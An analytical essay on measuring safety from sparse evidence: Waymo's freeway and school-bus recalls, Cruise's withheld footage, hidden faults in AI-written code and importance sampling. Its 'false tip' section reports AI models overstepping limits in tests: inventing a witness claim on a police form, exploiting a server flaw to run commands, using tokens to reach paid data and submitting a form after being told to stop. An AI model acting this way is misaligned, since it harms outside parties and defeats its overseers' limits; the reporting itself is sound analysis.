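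Researchers disagree about how short this time must be to indicate danger. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) points out that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that the correlation between near misses and crashes varies with location, threshold and study design. It concludes that near misses are reliable for ranking situations by risk but not for estimating how often crashes will happen.

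Extreme value theory is an attempt to get that estimate. The analyst takes all encounters below a threshold, say 1.5 seconds, and fits a curve to how far below it they fall. She then extends the curve to zero, where the vehicles collide. In the usual model, the share of near misses that fall more than y seconds below the threshold is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how quickly the curve falls away at the extreme. A crash corresponds to y = 1.5. Suppose σ is 0.2 seconds. If ξ is 0.1, about one near miss in 270 is a crash. If ξ is very close to zero, it is one in 1,800, and if ξ is −0.1, it is one in a million. With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data could not distinguish between these answers.

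*Simulating the Unseen* calls the assumptions about the curve's shape strong and hard to verify. Researchers need enough crashes to check a prediction against, and a company that has had that many needs the prediction less. Waymo has now had enough injury crashes for a useful test. It could estimate each city's crash rate from near misses alone and compare that with the actual rate.

Even an accurate curve covers only crashes that develop in the same way as the near misses. A car that brakes late for pedestrians will have many close calls before it hits one, but a car that occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at all will not brake and may have no close calls before its first collision.

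California now also collects reports of hard braking from companies testing self-driving cars. An event counts if the car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles an hour), on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour. Hard braking matters because other drivers may run into the car from behind. The State Assembly's paper cites a finding that 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions.

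A low count of hard-braking events does not necessarily mean that a car is safe. A car may brake hard for a shadow or for a child, and one that ignores both will record no events. Companies must report what kind of object triggered the braking, which will help to separate necessary braking from false alarms. The speed limit condition excludes many city streets, including the 25-mile-an-hour streets where nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes in the IIHS study happened.

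### Interruptions of software agents

A coding agent may ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The user can approve or reject the action, or interrupt the agent while it works. Developers can count rejections and interruptions much as California counted disengagements, and these counts also depend on how people supervise the agent.

Suppose a programmer reviews each of an agent's 1,000 actions and rejects 20. She then lets the agent carry out routine actions without asking, so that she reviews only 200 of the next 1,000, and rejects 10. Rejections have fallen from 2% to 1% of all actions but risen from 2% to 5% of the actions she reviewed. The agent may not have changed. If she turns off the permission requests, rejections will fall to 0% of all actions because she will no longer review any.

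A test driver can usually see the pedestrian the car is about to hit, but a programmer who approves a change may not recognize a security flaw in it. A low rejection rate may therefore mean only that the agent's mistakes are hard to see. To estimate how many harmful actions get through, a developer could have experts examine a random sample of the actions that users approved or never saw. If the experts check 500 and find nothing harmful, the 3/n bound puts the harmful share below 0.6% at 95% confidence. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, that still allows up to 60 harmful actions a day, plus any that the experts failed to recognize.

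## Incidents that average rates did not reveal

Rates of crashes, takeovers or rejected commands are not very informative until many of these events have occurred. But an investigator with good records of a single incident can sometimes find out exactly what the software did wrong.

On May 8, 2026, a police officer directing traffic by hand waved a Waymo robotaxi to a stop, and it stopped. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that other traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. The crash showed that the software could stop following an officer's instruction once the officer was out of sight. Engineers can test a repair by hiding the officer again and checking whether the car stays stopped. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway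 lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6 and filed a recall on November 19, six months after the crash.

One incident is a very poor guide to how often a failure happens. If a failure has occurred once in a million miles, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about once in 40 million miles to once in 180,000 miles. This range also assumes that no other case went unnoticed.

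In October 2025, federal investigators at NHTSA had a media report of one Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. They reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably already happened, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. They could not estimate how many, so they opened an investigation to find out.

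### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that a Waymo engineering director expected collisions to be more severe on freeways, and expected construction and police activity there to differ from what the company's cars encountered on city streets. Construction and police activity both caused problems within a year.

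Waymo's recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), lists the first incidents. One car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. In *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (CBS News), a passenger whose car drove through a construction zone that month said the car sped up despite signs, lights and police ahead.

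Waymo said the cause was that its software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. These faults need different repairs. A car with the first fault may detect the cones but still drive between them to avoid another hazard, while a car with the second doesn't detect that the lane is closed. The June update addressed both faults by improving the recognition of construction zones, ranking them higher against other hazards, and making a car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone.

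The recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo began installing the update on June 16, started to resume freeway driving on June 25, and had updated every car by June 29. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the return to freeways in July.

On November 5, three Waymo robotaxis entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back the traffic behind them on Interstate 280. Rivers (2026) says in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. On November 11, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states too.

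Waymo's November recall of 4,488 cars showed that the problem went beyond these two episodes. The company counted eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix.

The November incidents show that the June update did not stop Waymo's cars from entering closed lanes. It is unclear whether either original fault remained, because Waymo has said only that a car may enter a closed lane in unusual circumstances. The traffic break may involve a separate fault, since the obstacle there was a line of moving police cars.

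### How the average can still be good

Waymo's serious crash rate on surface streets is 95% below the human benchmark. The Los Angeles Times found in its own analysis of federal data that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, and reported this in the same article as the freeway ban, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

The freeway failures are consistent with these figures because Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Including the closed-lane incidents would not have changed a crash rate anyway, since the company reports no collisions or injuries from them.

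Several crashes in construction zones would hardly have changed the average either. If one in ten of the 13 incursions in April and May had ended in a serious crash, Waymo would have had 4.3 such crashes on surface streets instead of 3. Human drivers would have had about 58, so the reduction would have fallen from 95% to 93%, which is still an excellent result. Yet no road crew should have to accept a one-in-ten chance of a serious crash each time a robotaxi drives into its work site. The average barely reflects this danger because it covers hundreds of millions of miles, most of them nowhere near a construction zone.

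### Testing whether a fix worked

A period without failures after an update may be due to the repair or to luck. Let m be the number of failures expected at the old rate over the exposure since the update. If there have been no failures and m is at least 3, the developer can reject "no improvement" with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as the 3/n bound.

Showing a large improvement takes much longer than showing that there is any improvement at all. To claim at least a tenfold improvement, the developer needs a failure-free period in which the old software would have failed 30 times on average (m = 30). Software exactly ten times better would fail three times on average in that period, so it has a 5% chance of passing this test, while software a hundred times better has a 74% chance. If one failure occurs, the required m rises from 3 to 4.7 for any improvement and from 30 to 47 for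 a tenfold one.

These figures treat the old failure rate as known, but it is usually estimated from only a few failures. Suppose the old software failed three times, and the exposure since the update is r times the exposure before it. If the repair did nothing, the chance that all three failures fell in the earlier period is 1/(1 + r)³. For that chance to fall to 5%, the new software needs 1.71 times the old software's exposure without a failure.

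The table applies this to Waymo's freeway service, which ran for about six months before the May pause. In the incidents Waymo listed, cars entered construction zones on three separate days. The figures in the last column hold if the cars drive as many freeway miles a month as before and have no further failures.

| Claim about the repair | m needed if the old rate is known | m needed if the old rate comes from three failures | Time needed on the freeway |
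|---|---|---|---|
| It reduced the failure rate | 3 | 5.1 | 10 months |
| It at least halved the rate | 6 | 10.3 | 21 months |
| It cut the rate at least tenfold | 30 | 51 | about 9 years |

The calculation counts days rather than cars because cars that enter the same construction zone do not fail independently. Suppose Waymo's cars had no incursions from June 25 to the start of October, when the period covered by the November recall begins. The old rate of three bad days in 27 weeks implies about 1.6 in those 14 weeks, so there was a 21% chance of having none even if the update did nothing. Counting 13 independent failures instead of three bad days would put that chance at about 1 in 800 and wrongly suggest that the update had almost certainly helped.

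A recurrence is easier to interpret, because if engineers trace a new incursion to the fault they thought they had repaired, they know without statistics that the fault is still there. Measuring how much the update helped is harder. Waymo listed 13 incursions in the six months before the May pause, and 11 closed-lane incidents in the four and a half months after freeway driving resumed. Both periods averaged slightly more than two a month, which shows no improvement. But the rate per closure could have fallen, because Waymo had more cars by the autumn and had added Austin to its freeway service, and the two recalls may not count the same kinds of event.

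Closures are the best measure of exposure here, because a car that drives 10,000 miles on open freeways gives no evidence about how it handles cones. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and it could deliberately send these cars to planned closures. If they passed 300 different closures without an incursion, the 3/n bound would put the failure rate below 1% of closures, provided the closures were representative of those the robotaxis would meet. Miles driven before the update may count as evidence about other parts of the driving, but they can't show that this repair works.

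### School buses after the recall

Waymo traced the school-bus fault to a software update released on August 20, 2025, which changed how its cars predicted what others on the road would do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that, after the update, the software could classify a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could then drive on while the red lights were still flashing. The feature had not caused this behavior before the update.

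Waymo noticed in October that its cars were illegally passing school buses more often. It installed a software fix between November 5 and 17, and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 cars. It attributed 12 traffic citations to the fault but no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its updated cars were better than human drivers in these situations.

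Austin's school district counted 19 violations. The Robot Report describes a letter in which the district said that five of them came after Waymo had assured it that updates would solve the problem. Axios dates those five to November, when Waymo was still installing the fix, so some of the cars may not have had it yet.

That explanation does not fit an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The software had stopped correctly, and the violation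 followed from the worker's wrong answer. Waymo may therefore have repaired the August fault while its cars kept passing school buses for another reason. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

NHTSA opened a second investigation in November 2026 into whether the repair was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the repair. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number is not public.

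NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents came after the repair is weak evidence about the failure rate, because Waymo's cars drove far more miles in that period. They drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and mid-November 2025, when the fault was active across the fleet, and about 110 million from then until the end of June 2026. If the repair had not changed the rate per mile, about 86% of the incidents up to June would have come after it. If the true share was 60%, the rate fell by about three-quarters. School holidays and the mix of cities would alter these estimates, but the finding is compatible with a large improvement. It does show that violations continued after the recall.

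Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but police issue a citation only when they learn of a violation, and schools were closed for part of that time.

### Cruise and the missing footage

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and then stopped. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet. The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations* also gives this distance.

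Cruise met the California DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from the company mentioned that the car had then moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full footage ten days after the meeting. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that its staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, had internet trouble, and failed to point out the dragging.

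The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. According to the California State Assembly, the suspension covered both Cruise's deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had given NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

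The missing seconds would not have affected Cruise's crash rate, because the collision counts as one crash either way. But an investigator without them would see only that a human driver caused an accident and the robotaxi braked, and would miss the fault that made the robotaxi drive on with a person underneath.

Evidence from single incidents depends heavily on the operator's candour. Concealing one of 200 injury crashes changes a company's reported injury rate by half a percent, but if the company conceals the important part of one incident, a regulator may never learn that a fault exists, and the company's other cars will keep driving with it.

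Records that the operator does not control protect against this. The Austin school bus had its own cameras, and a video of the traffic break on Interstate 280 circulated widely. Quartz (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it notified state and federal regulators about the spring freeway problems itself. Regulators shouldn't have to rely on such openness, since the robotaxi's own cameras may have the only footage of an incident on an empty street at night. They can require the complete video and vehicle logs after every serious incident, instead of accepting a company's presentation of them.

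### Whether regulators overreact

A regulator who acts on a widely shared video may do more harm than good. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes on surface streets than human drivers do, and the closed-lane incidents hurt nobody. Some people who can no longer take a robotaxi on the freeway will drive themselves or hire a human driver, which may be less safe. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Human drivers break the same rules, and five of them also passed the school bus in the January incident in Austin.

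This argument has some force, particularly because nobody has compared Waymo's rate of incursions per closure with that of human drivers. But on November 5, three cars entered the same closure, which is evidence that the incidents were not isolated. Suppose 50 robotaxis reach a closure and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of driving into it. The chance that three or more go in is about 1 in 50,000, and even across 1,000 such closures, the chance of this happening at least once is only 2%. The three failures almost certainly had a common cause, such as an arrangement of cones that the software handles badly, and any other car running that software could make the same mistake there.

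When failures keep happening in the same way, a regulator can also better predict where the next one will happen. The DMV could conclude that road crews were in danger without knowing Waymo's incursion rate per million miles, because Waymo had updated its software after similar incidents in May and its cars had entered construction zones again.

The restriction also matched the evidence fairly well. It covered only freeways, where Waymo has no published crash comparison to weigh against the incidents. Waymo's record is strong on surface streets, where it still provides more than half a million trips each week, so a ban on all of its driverless service would have been much harder to defend. The DMV says it will keep the restriction until Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions", but it did not specify in its public statement how many closures the cars must pass without a failure.

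## AI-written code and agents whose mistakes surface late

When Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes, road crews, police officers or passengers were often there to see it. A mistake in a program often goes unnoticed when it is made, and a flaw that a coding agent introduces may stay hidden for years. Until somebody finds such flaws, the developer's incident count stays low whether the agent's code is good or bad.

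### Counting faults that have not surfaced

Leaving out the most recent code works only if every fault surfaces within a known time. In practice the delay varies widely, with a few faults causing trouble within a week and some still hidden after five years.

Suppose a company releases AI-written code at a steady rate for three months, and its faults take 24 months on average to surface. Suppose also that this lag is exponentially distributed, so a hidden fault is equally likely to surface in any month, however long it has been there. The probability that a fault surfaces within *a* months of release is then 1 − e^(−a/24).

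At the end of the three months, the faults' ages are spread evenly between zero and three months. Averaging the probability over those ages gives the share of faults that have surfaced. For T months of steady releases and an average lag of μ months, the share is

1 − (μ/T)(1 − e^(−T/μ)).

With T = 3 and μ = 24, 6.0% of faults have surfaced. When T is much shorter than μ, this share is roughly T/(2μ), because the average fault has had T/2 months to surface. If the company has had three incidents, its code probably contains about 50 faults, 47 of them still hidden. Because three is a small count, the 95% interval for the total is wide, from about 10 to 146. If the company has had no incidents, the 95% upper bound is still 50 faults.

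For a change that has caused no trouble so far, the developer knows only that any failure will come later than today. Statisticians call such data right-censored. Censoring makes new code look better than old code. If the company's programmers have released code steadily for five years, with the same fault rate and average lag as the agent, 63% of their faults have surfaced. The agent would appear to make less than a tenth as many faults per change as the programmers, only because its code is newer.

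Fast growth in output makes this worse. The table compares steady output with output that doubles every six months, again with an average lag of 24 months.

| Months of releases | Faults surfaced, steady output | Faults surfaced, output doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| 12 | 21.3% | 16.9% |
| 24 | 36.8% | 23.4% |
| 60 | 63.3% | 26.4% |

Growth in output has little effect on the share of faults that have surfaced after three months, but a large effect after several years. With steady output, the share eventually approaches 100%, but if output grows at a rate of g per month, the share can never exceed 1/(1 + gμ), which is 26.5% here. A company whose output keeps growing this fast will always have at least 2.7 hidden faults for each one it knows about.

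A developer can correct for the lag by dividing the number of incidents by the share that should have surfaced, but the result depends on the average lag. Three incidents in three months imply about 26 faults if the average lag is 12 months, and about 98 if it is 48 months. The developer can barely tell these cases apart from its own data, because every lag it has observed is shorter than three months, so it has to use an estimate of the average lag from older software.

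### How long faults stay hidden

The best measurements come from open-source projects, which publish the full history of their code. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) collected 5,914 publicly catalogued security flaws from 11 projects. They estimated when each flaw entered the code and measured the time until developers fixed it. Their estimate for a single flaw can be wrong by years, but the errors largely cancel in an average. For 1,171 flaws whose origin was already known, the average estimated lifetime was about 9% too long.

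The flaws lasted 1,501 days on average, or just over four years. The average was 758 days in Chromium, the code behind the Chrome browser, which is close to the 24 months assumed above. It was 1,733 days in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and 2,602 days in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic. An exponential curve fitted the lifetimes well up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of them. With an average of 1,501 days, only 3% of the flaws from three months of steady releases would have surfaced by the end of those three months, so three incidents would suggest about 100 flaws.

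Even these averages are probably too low, because they leave out flaws that nobody has found. The average age of flaws when they were fixed also rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that developers were adding flaws at least as fast as they fixed them than that they were adding fewer and working through the old ones. They reason that the second would have changed the shape of the age distribution, which stayed exponential.

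Ordinary bugs surface sooner. Linux developers often tag a bug fix with the change that introduced the bug. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) used these tags to measure how long 125,183 kernel bugs lasted. The average was 2.1 years, but the median was only 0.7 years. If the lags followed an exponential distribution with the same average, 38% of bugs would surface within a year and 9% would take more than five years. The actual figures were 57% and 13.5%.

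Early incidents therefore reveal a larger share of ordinary bugs than the formula suggests. However, most of those incidents come from bugs that surface quickly, so they are little help in estimating how many slow ones remain. One such slow bug was a memory leak that a developer accidentally introduced in August 2006 while fixing a deadlock in the kernel's networking code. It lasted until August 2025, and reproducing it required running one particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes.

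A bug can still cause harm after it is found, until someone fixes it. *SoK* (2026) follows 6,946 kernel bugs reported by syzbot, an automated system that feeds the kernel unusual inputs and records the crashes. The median time from the first crash to a confirmed fix was 35 days, and 13% of the bugs took more than a year. The median for hangs, whose cause is often far from the symptom, was 111 days.

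Nearly all of the delay in fixing race conditions, bugs in which the outcome depends on the exact timing of two operations, came before anyone knew about them. These bugs lasted 5.1 years on average in Qu's data, but once syzbot had caught a data race, a common form of race condition, developers typically fixed it in 15 days.

These lags come from large open-source projects written mostly by people. A company's private code has fewer outside readers, so its flaws may stay hidden longer. AI-written code may also contain a different mix of faults. A developer who uses a lag from these studies should try several values, as an assessor does with an uncertain prior.

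### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. Output meant merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes accepted into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they adopted AI tools, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to allow for company-wide trends.

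Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. Some of the increase came from company-wide trends. The researchers' main estimate is that AI itself raised the number of pull requests by a factor of 1.46.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment written by a person fell from 39% to 21%. AI review tools took over much of the work, and their coverage rose from 19% to 84%.

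Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier changes, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the 14 days after merging AI-written code, developers were about as likely to open a bug fix as a new feature in the same repository. The researchers take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out some loss of quality.

If AI-written changes had regularly broken the product on release, developers would probably have reverted more of them. But developers revert a change when it causes trouble soon and little else depends on it yet. If a security flaw turns up after two years, they will usually write a fix instead, because removing the old change would break everything built on it.

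A 14-day window is also too short to catch most slow faults. If the time until a fault surfaces is exponentially distributed with a mean of 24 months, the fault has a 1.9% chance of surfacing within 14 days. If AI doubled the share of changes with such a fault from 1% to 2%, the share that needed a fix within two weeks would rise by 0.02 percentage points. The significance test that He and colleagues report implies a margin of error of about 2.4 points for their comparison, more than 100 times that increase.

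Evidence from Linux supports the same concern. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) examines security fixes that left part of the problem in place or created a new one. Developers usually took 50 to 200 days to notice these faults. A spelling error in one fix leaked data, and nobody discovered it for 1,564 days.

The company also found that AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts. This shows that developers seldom labelled their reverts as AI-authored, but it does not measure how often they undid changes that AI had written.

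Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than the 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been repairing code that AI had just written. The researchers had no data to tell which. The company could find out if it tagged its fixes with the commits that introduced the bugs, as Linux developers do.

The study also ended before most slow faults could surface. AI-labelled work grew fastest after Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4.5 model in November 2025. Much of the AI-written code was therefore less than six months old in April 2026. With an average lag of 24 months, only about a tenth of the faults in code released steadily over five months would have surfaced, so even a complete list of incidents would have missed the rest.

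### Code that is hard to change or subtly wrong

Code that never fails can still be hard for the next developer to understand and change. This normally takes years to show, but researchers can test for it sooner by giving the code to new developers straight away. He et al. cite a controlled experiment by Borg et al. in which new developers extended code that earlier ones had written with AI help. The experiment found no sign that AI help had made the code harder to maintain.

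Observational studies are less reassuring. An earlier study by He of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, found faster work in the short term and more complex code in the long term. Other studies report that AI-generated code adds technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder, and that developers rewrite agents' code more often. These findings can be consistent with the experiment's, because one AI-assisted addition may be easy to extend while hundreds of them, each reviewed lightly, make a program harder to understand. The experiment also tested code that people had written with AI, which may be better than what an agent produces alone.

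An agent's mistake can also look like a sensible repair. *SoK* includes a test on 80 difficult kernel crashes, with AI models and human reviewers judging the patches. A Claude Fable 5 agent fully fixed 3 crashes and partly fixed 19, and a Codex 5.6 agent fully fixed 4 and partly fixed 17. The agents could not compile their patches or rerun the crash, so they would probably do better in normal use. They still edited at least one of the right files in more than 60% of cases, so a hurried reviewer would often have seen a plausible change in the right place. Whether a kernel patch is correct often depends on rules that no test covers, such as which lock a function must hold.

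### A false tip to the police

Agents also act directly on websites and other systems, and these actions can go unnoticed too. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. The model invented this, and Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page did not describe a suspect.

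Claude was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carried them out. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company as explaining that Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying anything or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms.

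Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28, 72 days after its AI model submitted it, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes the police department calling the delay "unacceptable". Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the police had not known about the tip. It had been marked as spam, so no investigator read it. That prevented harm, but it also meant that the police could not notice the problem and complain. An incident count made at the end of August would have omitted the false tip.

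The tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026. In another, a model encountered an error in a university's online analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to run its own commands. Other models used access tokens to get public data that normally requires a fee. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. Anthropic says the cases identified so far had "minimal real-world impact".

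The list covers only what the company has found so far, and it grows as the company searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first scan for a more serious problem, unauthorized access to outside systems, missed an incident from January 2026. That incident came to light only after the company found further transcripts in August.

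Customers complain within minutes when an agent takes down its own company's website. But if the agent submits a false form to a stranger's website, the stranger may never know, and the developer finds out only by reading the agent's transcripts. The developer can at least partly control this delay, because the transcripts exist from the first day. A company that checked them daily could have found the tip in July.

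Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations and built tools to detect and block such actions. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the tools blocked all known cases in a test. Blocking the known cases is a sensible minimum, but weak evidence that the tools would block new ones. If there were 20 known cases, the tools could block all 20 and still miss one in seven new cases of the same kind. Engineers will also tend to build tools that fit the cases they already know.

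### Which mistakes quick checks catch

Slow feedback is arguably a minor problem. A compiler rejects malformed code in seconds, automated tests catch many broken features in minutes, and monitoring reveals a crashed service almost immediately. Most of an agent's mistakes probably never reach a user. Detection may also be improving, since Qu reports that 69% of the kernel bugs introduced in 2022 were found within a year. Qu also trained a model to flag risky changes before release. In a test on 2024 data, it caught 92% of the changes that introduced bugs and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the safe ones.

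This reply is right about a large class of faults, but its figures are too favorable. The 69% is a share of the bugs introduced in 2022 that developers had found and fixed by January 2026, so the total omits any that were still hidden. Qu contrasts it with 0% for bugs introduced in 2010, but that 0% is hard to believe. Developers probably didn't use the tags much at that time, so a bug from 2010 would enter the data only if somebody fixed it years later. The 92% has a similar weakness, because the model's test could include only bugs that people had already found. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found no effect of modern automated crash-testing on the lifetimes of Linux security flaws up to 2020.

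The table groups mistakes by how they are discovered. The Linux figures are Qu's medians, and the figure for security flaws is the average from Alexopoulos and colleagues.

| Mistake | How it comes to light | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Code that does not compile | The compiler rejects it | Seconds |
| Change that breaks a tested feature | A test fails | Minutes |
| Crash in everyday use | Monitoring or customers report it | Minutes to days |
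| Use of a missing value (null pointer) | An unusual input causes a crash | 0.7 years in Linux |
| Memory leak | A machine runs out of memory | 1.4 years in Linux |
| Race condition | Two operations coincide | 2.6 years in Linux |
| Security flaw | A researcher or an attacker finds it | About 4 years |
| Unwanted action on an outside website | Someone reads the transcript | 72 days for the police tip |
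| Misunderstood requirement | A user notices the wrong result | Unknown |
| Code that is hard to change | Later work takes longer | No failure to count |

The order of the Linux bugs is uncertain because Qu classified them by keywords in developers' messages, and Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference between types of security flaw within Linux. The difference between the first three rows and the rest is much clearer. Quick checks catch mistakes that stop a program from doing something its developers thought to test or monitor, but they tend to miss those that leave the program working normally.

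Misunderstood requirements may become a bigger problem when an agent writes both the code and its tests. An agent that wrongly thinks a discount applies before tax will write a test that expects the same thing, and the test will pass. An AI reviewer may make the same mistake, much as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

Good checks also make the incident count a worse guide to the faults that remain. Suppose an agent introduces 200 quick faults and 50 slow ones in three months. Without checks, the company sees about 203 incidents, three of them from slow faults. With checks that stop 99% of the quick faults, it sees about five. The company should use the checks, because they make the software much better. But they cut incidents by 98% without reducing the number of slow faults.

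To learn about faults that surface late, the company can compare code of the same age. It would record whether a person or an agent wrote each change, and link every fix to the change that introduced the fault. After two years, it could compare the agent's changes from a given month with people's changes from the same month. Both groups would have had equal time to fail, so the company would not need to know the average lag. This works only if the two kinds of code do similar work and their faults are about equally hard to find. The agent will probably be obsolete by then, and the company would still have to judge how well the results apply to its successor.

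## Simulation and controlled tests

Comparing AI-written code with human code of the same age takes years, and measuring a self-driving fleet's death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Testers can get results sooner by creating difficult situations instead of waiting for them. A simulator can expose a self-driving car to thousands of reckless drivers overnight, and a developer can give a coding agent the same hard task repeatedly. Systems fail far more often in these tests than in ordinary use, so testers need a way to convert the test failure rate into a rate for ordinary use.

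### Importance sampling

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in every 100,000 miles of city driving, and a self-driving car hits 2% of these pedestrians. That is one crash every 5 million miles, so an engineer who simulates ordinary traffic needs about 500 million miles to see 100 crashes. If she instead makes a pedestrian step out in half of the simulated miles, she should see about 5,000 pedestrians and 100 crashes in 10,000 miles.

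The simulated car crashes once every 100 miles, but only because pedestrians step out far too often. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each crash a weight, which is the real probability of the situation divided by its probability in the simulation. Here the weight is 1/100,000 divided by 1/2, or 1/50,000. The estimated crash rate is

(1/N) × Σ p(x)/q(x),

where N is the number of simulated miles, the sum covers the miles that ended in a crash, and p and q are the real and simulated probabilities of the situation x. With 100 crashes in 10,000 miles, this gives one crash per 5 million miles. The engineer gets the right answer, to within about 20%, from one fifty-thousandth of the driving.

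This works only if she knows how often pedestrians really step out. If they do it once every 20,000 miles, the true rate is one crash per million miles and her estimate is five times too low. Simulating a million miles instead of 10,000 would shrink the margin of error from 20% to 2%, but the estimate would still be about five times too low.

A missing scenario also makes the estimate too low. Suppose the car meets a flooded road once in a million miles and crashes half the time, but the simulator includes no floods. Floods add five crashes per 10 million miles to the two involving pedestrians, so the true rate is 3.5 times the estimate. The engineer can't correct this by changing the weights, because none of her simulated runs includes a flood.

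She can also concentrate too heavily on the dangers she knows about. Suppose the car crashes once in 10 million miles of otherwise uneventful driving. Her simulation has only 5,000 uneventful miles, so it will almost certainly contain no such crash. If it does contain one, that crash has a weight of about 2 and raises her estimate a thousandfold. The method is correct on average over many repetitions, but a single run will probably give her an answer that is too low.

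### Simulated crash rates

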